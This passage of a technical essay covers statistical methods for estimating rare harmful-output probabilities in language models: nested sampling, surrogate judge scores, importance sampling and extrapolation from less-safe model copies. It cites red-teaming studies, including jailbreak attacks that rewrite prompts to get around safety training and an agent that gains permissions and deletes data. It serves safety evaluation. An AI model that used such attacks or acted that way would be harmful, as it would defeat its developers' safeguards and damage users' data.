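For the invented judge this ratio is 10, so other inefficiencies easily cancel the gain. A corrected run with 1,000 live points makes about 2,340 replacements, so at 20 moves each it uses about 48,000 outputs and has an error of 32%. Simple sampling with the same number of outputs would find about 48 harmful ones, for an error of 14%.

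A wide plateau does much less damage if the event is far rarer than the outputs above it. Suppose p = 10⁻⁶ and the judge ties the refusals but ranks everything else finely. One can draw outputs until 1,000 score above the plateau and then start nested sampling from those:

| β | Outputs to find 1,000 above the plateau | Outputs for the rest of the climb | Simple sampling at equal error | Saving |
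|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 230,000 | 81 million | 335 times |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 184,000 | 98 million | 345 times |
| 10⁻³ | 1 million | 138,000 | 126 million | 111 times |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10 million | 92,000 | 178 million | 18 times |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 million | 46,000 | 303 million | 3 times |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 billion | 0 | 1 billion | none |

A plateau with 99% of the outputs does not increase the computation needed here. The saving in computation is slightly larger than the factor of 260 for a score without ties, because near the start of a run, direct draws take less computation than 20 moves per replacement. The saving disappears as β approaches p.

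The last row is for a judge that only answers yes or no, where β equals p, so the ratio β/p is 1. Nested sampling then has no advantage over simple sampling, whichever correction it uses. Latz and colleagues describe how, in practice, the program stays in its first sampling loop until it has drawn a full set of live points inside the rare event.

These methods don't use the exact probability of each output, which language models provide. In *Nested Sampling over Discrete Structures*, Braams (2025) proposes weighting each distinct sample by its known probability divided by an estimate of the chance that the run would visit it. Repeated samples then help to measure the total. If a model's refusals were mostly a few stock sentences, adding up their probabilities would measure much of the plateau directly. But to show this way that β is below 10⁻³, the refusals already seen would have to account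 for 99.9% of the probability, which is unlikely if the model varies its wording. Braams had not yet tested the method numerically.

### When every live point ties

If nβ is small, a run may start with no live points above the plateau. In the earlier StrongREJECT example, 99.89% of outputs score 0, so about a third of runs with 1,000 live points would start this way. Dividing the live points among many small runs makes such starts more likely. Even with β = 0.01, about 90% of runs with ten live points would start with none above the plateau.

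Fowlie and colleagues call a tie among all the live points the worst case, and say that it affects every variant of nested sampling they know. The tied points don't show whether any outputs score higher, so it is unclear whether to continue the run. The factor 1 − q/n is zero when every point is tied. Their own formula gives e^(−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)), which is about 0.56/n, or 0.00056 with 1,000 live points. That number depends only on n, so it would be the same whether β was 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³⁰. The run does establish the rule-of-three bound, that β is probably below 0.003.

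In splitting methods, this situation is called extinction. When it happens, the algorithm of Bréhier and colleagues stops and returns zero, and its estimates are correct on average only if these zeros are included. In the StrongREJECT example, discarding the failed runs and averaging the others would give an estimate about 1.5 times too high.

Fowlie and colleagues suggest adding live points before clearing a plateau, until enough of them lie above it. In the StrongREJECT example, getting 1,000 points above the plateau takes about 910,000 draws. If the model never produces an output above the plateau, the search never ends. Someone who stops after N draws without finding one can conclude that β, and therefore p, is probably below 3/N, the same bound simple sampling would have given.

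## Choosing a harm score that can rank harmless outputs

If a model refuses almost every time, nested sampling can get past the refusals with fewer draws than simple sampling only if the score ranks some refusals above others. The higher-ranked refusals must also be easier to turn into harmful replies.

The detailed-balance argument used for flat scores also gives a limit on how much ranking the refusals can help. Let β again be the probability that an output scores above the refusals' plateau, and suppose a finer score picks out a group of top-ranked refusals that make up a share r of all outputs. A regeneration move that starts in this group then gets above the plateau with probability at most β/r. If β is 10⁻⁴ and r is 1%, the limit is one move in 100, compared with one in 10,000 from a random refusal. A run comes close to this limit only if the group contains the refusals that a single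 move is most likely to turn into something more harmful. If the ranking is unrelated to harm, moves from the group succeed no more often than moves from a random refusal.

Some kinds of bad behaviour have a natural scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies excessive resource consumption, using a search that seeks higher values of a graded severity measure instead of relying on a yes/no label. Harmful advice has no such obvious unit, so the ranking has to come from the judge or a substitute for it.

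### Where the ties come from

A judge that gives a yes-or-no label has usually computed a finer-grained score first. A typical classifier produces a number called a logit, converts it to a probability q, and compares q with a threshold. Either the logit or q would break the ties that the label creates, and both rank outputs in the same order because the logit, ln(q/(1 − q)), increases with q.

The new order may not mean anything among refusals. Developers train and test classifiers to tell harmful text from harmless text, which doesn't require ranking the harmless texts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) points out that guard models (classifiers that screen requests or replies) can rank unsafe examples well around the threshold and still give badly calibrated probabilities. Poor calibration doesn't affect nested sampling, but a run spends most of its time far below the threshold, and ranking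 well near the threshold is little evidence of ranking well there.

Rounding can give different replies the same score, which using a logit instead of a probability can avoid. Computers store probabilities near 0 much more precisely than probabilities near 1. In the common 32-bit format, 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²¹ are different numbers, but any probability above about 1 − 3 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to exactly 1. If a classifier reports the probability that a reply is safe, the most harmless replies can therefore all tie at 1, even if the same classifier's probability of harm would distinguish them.

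Other scores near 0 or 1 are harder to fix. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found 99.8% of its scores pinned at 0 or 1. A guard that Na trained to score each reply in a single pass gave smooth scores. The reasoning guard's logits could be used as scores, but they may partly reflect how firmly the written reasoning states its conclusion. Averaging over several rounds of reasoning would break few ties, because two rounds on the same text disagreed only 2.5% of the time.

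When the rubric is coarse, the judge's token probabilities are again the best source of a finer score. The StrongREJECT judge that Angell and colleagues used picks one of five grades. Averaging these grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, produces a nearly continuous score. Sampling the grade several times and taking the mean approximates this score. That works tolerably when the judge's grade varies between 0.5 and 0.75, but it does very little to rank refusals. If the judge would grade a refusal above 0 once in 10,000 tries, the mean of ten grades is still 0 about 99.9% of the time.

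Caps also produce ties. If a program cuts off a reward model's score at some minimum, removing the cutoff restores the original order. The StrongREJECT rubric applies a different sort of cap by scoring every refusal 0. Rating refusals for how specific and convincing they are, as the rubric does for other replies, would separate them, but probably not usefully, because a refusal can be very specific and convincing about why the model won't help.

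Finally, the refusals may be uniform. A finer score can't separate identical refusals, and if they differ only in wording, it can only rank the wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, gave different scores to paraphrases of sentences it had classified as safe, and that smaller guard models were even less consistent. At best, this variation acts like Skilling's random labels, which correct the arithmetic without guiding the search, but it can also draw the run toward odd wordings that the judge overrates.

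A small trial can help distinguish a useful ranking from noise. The trial runs 1,000 regeneration moves from the top-ranked 1% of refusals and 1,000 from random refusals, then counts how many end above the plateau. With β = 10⁻⁴, a perfect ranking could give about ten successes from the first group, compared with an expected 0.1 from the second.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how a judge's scores are distributed over harmless outputs alone. Na's 99.8% covers a whole benchmark, which mixes harmful and harmless cases. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) plots scores separately for safe, unsafe, and harmless but unusual texts, but these are inputs to a model, not its replies. The detector sorts the inputs into clusters, and its separation of safe from unsafe ranges from almost perfect in some clusters to nonexistent in others. Anyone planning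 a nested-sampling run would therefore have to measure the spread of scores for their own judge and model.

### Level-set surrogates

Suppose a finer score is available. Latz and colleagues give a condition under which it can replace the original one. They call g a level-set surrogate for f if, for every number λ, there is a number κ such that

{outputs with f > λ} = {outputs with g > κ}.

The condition means that every super-level set of f is also a super-level set of g. If f is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest, the condition requires only that some threshold on g pick out exactly the harmful outputs. Below that threshold, g can rank the harmless outputs in any order. In Latz and colleagues' Gaussian test, the surrogate was the variable itself.

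A finer version of the same judge's score can fail this test. Suppose the judge reports its most probable grade, and consider two replies:

| | Judge's probabilities | Reported grade | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 60% on 0.75, 40% on 0.25 | 0.75 (harmful) | 0.55 |
| Reply B | 55% on 0.5, 45% on 1 | 0.5 (not harmful) | 0.725 |

The weighted average ranks B above A, so any threshold on it that includes A also includes B. Using the average only to break ties solves this. Adding a fifth of the average to the reported grade ranks the refusals but never moves an output past one with a higher grade, because it adds at most 0.2 and the grades are 0.25 apart. A threshold of 0.75 therefore still selects exactly the event. The same method works with any other score between 0 and 1, including one from a different model.

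The drawback is that the original judge must grade every attempted move. If that judge is slow or expensive, the user could run the sampler on a faster or less expensive surrogate alone and use the judge only at the end. Latz and colleagues' Lemma 3.2 allows swapping the function after the run, keeping the same dead points and their estimated shares of probability. In a footnote, they suggest stopping when the run first removes a point in the event and taking the remaining probability as the estimate. This is right with an exact surrogate, because everything ranked higher is also in the event, but it can be badly wrong with an inexact one.

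### When the surrogate picks out different outputs

Suppose a run climbs on a cheap surrogate with 1,000 live points and stops when X reaches 10⁻⁵. The table gives invented figures for how often the original judge would find harm at each stage of the climb:

| Remaining probability | Share harmful | Probability of harm | Removals | Harmful dead points expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10⁻³ | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6,908 | 0.0007 |
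| 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,605 | 4.6 |
| below 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 5 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | none | none |

The true p is 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, but the run's estimate is 10⁻⁵. Four fifths of the outputs above the surrogate's threshold are harmless, which makes the estimate too high, and a third of the harmful outputs fall below the threshold, which makes it too low. The first error is larger here, but with other numbers the two could cancel and make the estimate correct by accident.

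The remedy is to send the dead points and the final live points to the original judge. The i-th dead point carries a share of probability

wᵢ = (1/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁱ⁻¹,

which is roughly X/n at the moment of its removal. The corrected estimate adds up the shares of the harmful dead points, then adds the final X multiplied by the harmful share of the live points. The Poisson argument that gave the unbiased estimate (1 − 1/n)ᴷ also applies to this sum. If the replacements are exact draws and the surrogate has no ties, the sum is correct on average however badly the surrogate ranks the outputs.

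In one run, the judge might find four harmful dead points, removed when X was 4 × 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁴, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. Each point's share is its X divided by 1,000, and the shares add up to 0.57 × 10⁻⁶. If 200 of the final 1,000 live points are harmful, they contribute 10⁻⁵ × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The corrected estimate is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, about 17% below the true value. Stopping at the first harmful dead point would have given 4 × 10⁻⁴, about 130 times too high.

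At 20 moves per replacement, this run produces about 231,000 outputs, but the original judge scores only 12,500 of them. The same points can also be rescored if the definition of harm later changes.

### When rescoring becomes unreliable

A harmful output that dies early carries a large share. To see the effect on the variance, let X̄ be the average remaining probability at the surrogate score of a harmful output. The run removes n points for each unit by which ln X falls, and each carries a share X/n. Leaving aside the uncertainty in X itself, the relative error comes out as

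√(X̄/(np)).

Setting this equal to simple sampling's 1/√(Np) shows that the rescored run is about as precise as n/X̄ simple draws. A surrogate that ranks every harmful output near the top makes X̄ very small. One that ranks outputs at random gives X̄ = ½, so a run with 1,000 live points is only about as precise as 2,000 simple draws, however many moves it makes.

In the example, X̄ is 0.016, almost entirely because of the 3% of harm that the surrogate ranks among the ordinary outputs in the top row. By the formula, the run is only as accurate as about 61,000 simple draws, though it uses 231,000 outputs. Most runs are much more accurate than this suggests. About one run in 1,450 removes a harmful output from the top row, and its estimate can be as much as 300 times too high. The other runs miss that 3% of p, which barely affects their estimates, and their typical error is about 25%. Simple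 sampling with 231,000 outputs would find no harmful outputs about half the time.

The underestimate is worse if the surrogate misses a whole kind of harm. Suppose the harmful outputs in the top row had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶, half of the new total. About 98% of runs would still remove no harmful output there, so their estimates would be about half the true probability, and nothing in the results would show that any harm was missed.

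Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about surrogates for importance sampling. A surrogate that also gives high scores to some harmless outputs wastes samples, but one that gives low scores to some harmful outputs can make the estimate very unstable. They therefore suggest scoring a necessary condition for the event. If the event is that an AI agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data, the surrogate could check for a delete command. It would also give high scores to failed attempts, but it wouldn't miss the successful ones. For a request for dangerous instructions, a comparable surrogate might check whether the reply contains any steps at all.

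Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, correct an inexact surrogate with a single factor instead of rescoring the run. They use the identity

probability of harm = probability above the surrogate threshold × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of outputs above the threshold that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful outputs that lie above it. In the example, this gives 10⁻⁵ × 0.2/0.65, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁶.

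Wang and colleagues first measured precision and recall on labelled replies to attacks in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get around another's safety training. When they switched to a different style of attack, the factor based on those measurements gave an error of about 42%. Measuring it again reduced the error to 2.93%. The surrogate and the rule for setting its threshold worked without changes, so the surrogate could still rank replies even though the old factor gave the wrong probabilities.

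Recall is also hard to measure when harm is rare, because it requires a representative sample of harmful outputs. Wang and colleagues had many harmful outputs because 5% to 25% of their attacks succeeded. They obtained smaller probabilities of harm by assuming that only a small fraction of users were attackers.

### The ideal score and the problem of learning it

The best surrogate, which Yang and colleagues consider, would be the probability that a partial output will end in the event if the model continues it. This score is perfectly aligned with the event, and it rises or falls with every token as harm becomes more or less likely. But before the first token the score equals p, so anyone who could compute it would already know the probability being estimated.

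Computing the score exactly requires summing over all possible continuations. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. One could instead train a model to predict the score from examples, but ordinary sampling produces only one harmful example per 1/p outputs. Yang and colleagues conclude that learning the score is itself a difficult rare-event problem.

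This score has another problem in nested sampling, which ranks finished outputs. Once an output is complete, the probability that it will end in the event is either 0 or 1, so the ideal score is again a yes/no label. One possible solution is to rank each output by the highest score it reached while the model was writing it, much as Bréhier and colleagues rank random paths by their highest point. Two refusals would then receive different scores if one had come closer to compliance along the way.

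This ranking would spread the refusals out. The ideal score's average over the possible next tokens equals its current value, so Ville's inequality implies that if the overall probability of harm is p, at most a share p/s of outputs ever reach a score of s. If p is 10⁻⁶, at most one output in 10,000 ever reaches a 1% chance of harm. If the first token or two determine whether the model refuses, the score would still jump past most of the intermediate values.

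When harm is common, a model can learn something close to the ideal score. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) took the first 5 to 15 tokens of models' replies to 3,000 harmful prompts. They sampled 16 continuations of each opening and trained a guard model to predict the share that would be unsafe. Its squared error was on average 79.6% lower than that of the best alternative they tested.

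Sixteen continuations are far too few to measure rare harm. If an opening leads to harm once in 10,000 tries, all 16 continuations will be safe 99.8% of the time, and the guard's training target will be 0, the same as for an opening that never leads to harm. A guard trained this way might still rank rare cases sensibly by generalizing from common ones. Huang and colleagues tested the accuracy of the guard's probabilities, but they didn't test how well it ranked openings with such small chances of harm.

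Yang and colleagues' argument therefore rules out getting the ideal score easily, but an estimator doesn't need it. Rescoring keeps the estimate correct on average under any ranking, so if a surrogate is trained on jailbreaks or on a less careful model, only its ordering has to carry over to the model being tested. Yang and colleagues use a separate, imperfect signal to guide their own search.

Liu and colleagues show that this ordering strongly affects how many samples are needed. Their method sorts partial outputs into groups, generates more continuations from promising groups, and applies the original score to the weighted results at the end, so it too is unbiased under any ranking. They tested several rankings on a story prompt for which the probability of a toxic continuation was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. To match the accuracy of simple sampling, the method needed about 5.6 times as many samples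 with random groups and 2.6 times as many when it grouped unfinished stories by toxicity score. Liu and colleagues attribute the second result to most stories getting similar, uninformative scores early on. The best ranking, which used the model's internal activations first and the toxicity score later, needed slightly less than half as many samples as simple sampling.

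## Importance sampling as the alternative

Nested sampling draws only from the model under test, so it needs a score that ranks harmless outputs to move toward harmful ones. Importance sampling draws from a second model that produces harmful outputs often, then corrects for the difference between the two models. It uses only a yes/no judgment of whether each output is harmful, so plateaus in the harm score don't bias it.

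### Weighting outputs from another model

Let P(y) be the probability that the model under test, or target model, writes the output y. Adding up P(y) over all harmful outputs gives p. Now let Q(y) be the probability that the other model, called the proposal model, writes the same output. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ P(y) = Σ Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y), summing over harmful outputs.

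The last sum is an average over the proposal model's outputs, in which a harmful output counts as its weight, P(y)/Q(y), and a harmless one counts as zero. To estimate p, one draws N outputs from the proposal model, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by N.

Suppose a model has only two harmful replies to some request, A with probability 8 × 10⁻⁷ and B with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷, so p = 10⁻⁶. A proposal model gives A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time. Both replies then have a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Out of 100 outputs from the proposal model, about 50 are harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁶/100 = 10⁻⁶. Its relative error is 10%. Simple sampling would need 100 million outputs to do as well.

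The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every harmful output the target can. Angell et al. and Yang et al. both use an altered copy of the target model as the proposal.

Computing a weight requires the output's probability under both models. The proposal model's token probabilities are available as it generates the text, and running the target model once over the finished text gives the target's probabilities. This is easy for a developer but impossible for an outsider who receives only text. Angell and colleagues list the need for access as a limitation, because building their proposal requires the target model's parameters. The probabilities must also match the decoding settings of interest, since a different temperature changes P(y). If the model reasons before it answers, the weight must cover the reasoning too, even when the judge reads only the answer.

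### The error and the ideal proposal

Let r be the share of the proposal model's outputs that are harmful, and let v be the variance of the weights among those harmful outputs, divided by the square of their mean. In this notation, the variance formula that Yang and colleagues give leads to a relative error of

√(((1 − r)/r + v/r)/N).

The first term comes from having too few hits, and the second from hits having unequal weights. If the proposal is the target model, r = p and v = 0, so the error is the same as for simple sampling, √((1 − p)/(Np)). In the example with two replies, r = 0.5 and v = 0, so 100 outputs give an error of 10%.

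Both terms are zero for a proposal that produces only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the target model does. This ideal proposal has Q(y) = P(y)/p for every harmful y. Every weight then equals p, so a single output would give the exact answer. But calculating Q(y) requires knowing p, the probability being estimated. The final live points of a perfect nested-sampling run follow exactly this distribution, and p is unknown there too.

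A proposal model can produce harmful outputs often enough but in the wrong proportions. Suppose it gives reply A 49.9% of the time and reply B 0.1%. The hit rate r is still 0.5, but B's weight is now 2 × 10⁻⁴, more than 100 times A's. As a result, v is about 20, and the relative error with 100 outputs rises from 10% to 63%.

### Why long outputs are harder

An output's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models accumulate. As a simplified case, suppose the target model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step, while the proposal model chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Each ratio is then either 0.83 or 1.25. The average weight over all outputs stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.042 per token:

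| Length in tokens | Average squared weight |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 7.7 |
| 200 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives both necessary and sufficient sample sizes in terms of this average, which equals one plus the chi-square divergence, a standard measure of mismatch. To estimate p, the distribution to match is the ideal proposal, and the corresponding number is (1 + v)/r. If the mismatch in the table also held among harmful outputs, it would barely change the required number of samples for ten tokens but would multiply it by thousands for 200 tokens, and reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer.

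The proposal model should therefore differ from the target where this makes harm more likely, and match it closely everywhere else. Angell and colleagues mix some of the target model's token probabilities back into those of the altered copy. This reduces the mismatch and ensures that the proposal can produce any output the target can. Yang and colleagues saw no sign that their method did much worse as outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens, but a typical harmful answer is much longer than 50 tokens.

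### When the proposal misses half the event

Suppose again that p = 10⁻⁶. Half of this probability comes from replies that list harmful instructions as numbered steps, and half from replies that put the same instructions into a story. The proposal model gives these numbered steps in 20% of its outputs but tells such a story in only one output in 100,000. A reply with steps therefore has a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and a story 0.05.

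About 99% of runs with 1,000 outputs contain no story. These runs contain about 200 replies with steps, and their estimates are near 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value. The usual error calculation uses only the outputs in the run, so it gives a relative error of about 6% and a 95% interval from roughly 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is far below the true value.

In nearly all the remaining runs, a single story adds 0.05/1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate and makes it about 50 times too high. These rare overestimates keep the average correct. The full formula gives a relative error of about 500%, not 6%. It would take about 300,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one story. If the proposal could never produce a story, the estimate would stay at half the true value however many outputs one drew.

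The standard checks don't detect this because they rely on the same outputs. One check, the effective sample size, compares the weights in a run and falls when a few dominate. In the runs without stories, all the harmful outputs have the same weight, so this check gives a perfect result. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size can stay high even when undiscovered parts of the event make the true variance arbitrarily large.

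Stopping when the estimated variance is small enough doesn't work either. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however badly the proposal matches the target. In one of the paper's examples, the estimate converges only at an exponentially large sample size.

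Harmful outputs from another source, such as simple sampling, a nested-sampling run or a differently altered copy, can reveal the problem. One can compute the weight of each such output under the original proposal. If a story has a weight of 0.05 when all the other weights are near 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, the proposal is missing something. But this check works only if the other source finds the kind of output that the proposal misses.

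### Tests on harmful requests

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the 313 StrongREJECT requests and the five models described earlier. For each model, they used 10% of the requests to choose a single proposal, then drew 1,000 outputs from it for every request. They compared the resulting estimates with the share of harmful answers in 10,000 simple samples.

Most of the estimates agreed closely with these reference values. Overall, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than simple sampling, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. With simple sampling, 500 outputs for a request with p = 10⁻⁴ would include no harmful answer 95% of the time.

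The error depended on the proposal. A stronger alteration produced more harmful outputs but moved the copy further from the original, which made the weights more uneven. For every model, the proposal that Angell and colleagues selected gave a lower error than the fixed strengths they tried.

They also estimated how often two models flatter the user (sycophancy) or invent facts (hallucination) in reply to ordinary questions, 20 for each behaviour. A larger model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for the behaviour and for coherence, and an answer counted if both ratings were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as simple sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

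These tests provide little evidence about probabilities below 10⁻⁴, because a reference value from 10,000 samples is either zero or at least 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues left out the requests with a reference value of zero, 82% of the total for Olmo-3-7B. This also distorts the comparison near the limit. A request with p = 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples. It is included only if that happens, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high, so a perfect estimate would look too low by the same factor.

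The smallest reported estimate, 5 × 10⁻¹², is for Phi-4 and a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. An estimate this small means that all the harmful answers in the sample must have had tiny weights, so Phi-4 would hardly ever write them. Phi-4 may have other harmful answers that it is more likely to write but that the proposal didn't produce. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same question was exactly zero, which can't be true of a model that gives every token some probability. Very small estimates from importance sampling therefore need an independent check the most.

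### Tests down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could measure independently. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a Google model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a particular token, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Others required three tokens, in a fixed order or any order, or a high score from a simple profanity classifier.

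Importance sampling can compute its final estimate from a yes/no event, but it needs more information to find a proposal when harm is very rare. Angell and colleagues' method needs harmful outputs to tune its proposal, so Yang and colleagues use a surrogate score instead. For the token events, this score was the average log-probability of the target token, which had also guided the chains in their comparison.

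The rarest token in that comparison has a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, but it appeared in 26% of outputs from the altered copy. The table shows how many ten-token outputs each method needed on GPT-2 Small for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column also includes the computing time needed to prepare the proposal.

| Event | Probability | Simple sampling | Importance sampling | Saving in computing time |
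|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and" in order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | none (60 times slower) |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| One token, average of ten events | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |

Preparing a proposal for a token event took 38,400 outputs and about three and a half minutes on one graphics processor, while drawing the 349 outputs took less than two seconds. At the measured speed, simple sampling would take more than four days. For common events, the preparation takes more computation than it saves.

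Estimates were easiest to verify for the token events on GPT-2 Small. For those rarer than 10⁻⁷, importance sampling cut computing time by an average factor of over 800, even when Yang and colleagues required more accurate estimates. With only 128 outputs per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 15. The savings were generally smaller on Gemma-2. At the factor-of-ten standard, importance sampling needed fewer outputs than simple sampling in 230 of 235 token tests and 44 of 47 profanity tests.

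These results depend on a surrogate that fits the event well. Yang and colleagues used a proposal prepared for the token "connect" to estimate the probabilities of other events. The error was smallest for the original event and grew when they allowed alternative tokens or required additional ones. A harmful answer can take many forms, and nobody has a surrogate for it as precise as the log-probability of a single token.

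Yang and colleagues also show that squared relative error, the usual measure, can hide the fact that a proposal misses part of the event. An underestimate adds at most 1 to it, while an estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801. For one token with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were scattered and mostly too low, yet by squared relative error this event showed the largest improvement over simple sampling of any they compared. They therefore measure errors on a logarithmic scale.

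### Extrapolating from more common behaviour

Importance sampling has to find harmful outputs before it can weight them. Extrapolation avoids this by measuring more common events and extending the trend to the rare one.

In 2024, Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compared the two approaches in the earlier setting, where the prompt is random and the event is a single next token. For importance sampling, they changed the distribution of prompts rather than the model. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* summarizes the comparison. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. The kind of importance sampling that adjusted each position in the prompt separately did better on the smaller models, while the kind that took a random walk through whole prompts did better on the larger ones.

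The extrapolation methods ran the model on ordinary prompts, fitted a probability distribution to its internal activations or final scores, and calculated p from the fit. The better one splits each activation into two parts and assumes that the parts are independent. It can then combine the first part from any prompt with the second part from any other, so 65,000 prompts give over four billion combinations. Both importance-sampling methods beat this method. The simpler extrapolation method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was barely better than always giving the same estimate.

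ARC is still interested in extrapolation because finding an example can be infeasible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Suppose a model uses the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 to scramble its input into a 256-bit output. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives that output a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, applies the idea to whole answers. It blends the target model with a less safe copy by taking a weighted average of the scores that the two models give each possible next token. The weight α runs from 0 for the copy to 1 for the target. The method measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to α = 1.

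If the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% of the time at α = 0.6, the line predicts 10⁻⁴ at α = 1. With 100 outputs at each point, the 1% is a single harmful answer. With two, the prediction would be 8 × 10⁻⁴. The full method measures more points, which makes the line steadier, but it still assumes that the line stays straight where there are no measurements. Its developers observed the straight line in experiments and say that it may not hold elsewhere.

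They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using prompts from the HarmBench collection of harmful requests. Among prompts that got no harmful answer in 100 tries, they checked how well the method could pick out those that got at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries. It matched simple sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it also beat importance sampling. However, the test measures how well a method ranks prompts, and a method can rank them well even if all its probability estimates are ten times too low. The importance sampling in the test drew directly from the less safe copy, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to make the weights more even.

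A commenter objected that the two models may fail in different ways. Suppose we want to estimate how often the target model insults the user. It says "numbskull" once in a million outputs and "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe copy says "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. Adding more of the copy to the blend makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon". The line therefore gives an estimate of about one in a million, but the true rate is 11 in a million. Importance sampling from the same copy would usually give the same underestimate.

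Training the copy to find the target model's failures might help, but the commenter warned that the copy could also learn to give one insult such a high score that the target model's scores no longer matter. They suggested instead limiting how much more likely the blend can make any token than the target model does. If the limits for all the tokens in an output multiply to 10,000, no event can be more than 10,000 times as likely under the blend. If the blend then caused harm half the time, p would have to be at least 5 × 10⁻⁵. This lower bound would hold even if the blend missed most of the ways the target model can fail. But if each token could become twice as likely, the total limit for 100 tokens would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and the bound would be useless. The limits would have to be close to 1 for all but a few tokens.

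### The three methods compared

In the table, N is the number of outputs and n is the number of live points. The formula for nested sampling assumes perfect replacements and no plateaus.

| | Simple sampling | Nested sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's outputs | Outputs, and the ability to continue a chosen opening | Output probabilities under both models, and a suitable proposal model |
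| Use of the harm score | Only whether an output is in the event | Ranks all outputs, including harmless ones | Only whether an output is in the event |
| Relative error | √((1 − p)/(Np)) | √(ln(1/p)/n) | √(((1 − r)/r + v/r)/N) |
| Characteristic failure | No hits, so the estimate is zero | Plateaus bias the estimate or stop the climb, and copied live points miss separate regions | The proposal misses part of the event, so the estimate is usually too low and its error bar too small |

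To estimate p = 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 30%, simple sampling needs about 10¹⁰ outputs. Ideal nested sampling needs about 230 live points and 4,800 removals, or roughly 95,000 outputs at 20 moves per replacement.

The formula for importance sampling doesn't contain p, so the rarity of the event affects only how hard it is to find a good proposal. With r = 0.3 and v = 9, reducing the error to 30% would take about 360 outputs, plus the work of preparing the proposal. This is probably optimistic, since in the tests by Yang and colleagues about as many outputs gave estimates only within a factor of ten, even though the events were more common.

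## Level-by-level estimators tested on language models

The figure of 95,000 outputs given above for ideal nested sampling comes from a formula. No published study appears to have run Skilling's form of nested sampling on a language model's harmful outputs. Eshra and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both review earlier work on rare behaviour in language models, and neither review mentions such a study. The closest evidence comes from splitting methods, which are related to nested sampling.

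Researchers tried splitting on image classifiers before language models. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019), which Parulekar and Liu name as their precursor, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues used adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate how often a classifier fails a safety requirement. Their sampler changed images in small random steps and rejected any step that took the score below the current level. Text can't be changed in equally small steps, and the language-model studies of 2026 get around this in different ways.

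### Moving through numbers instead of words

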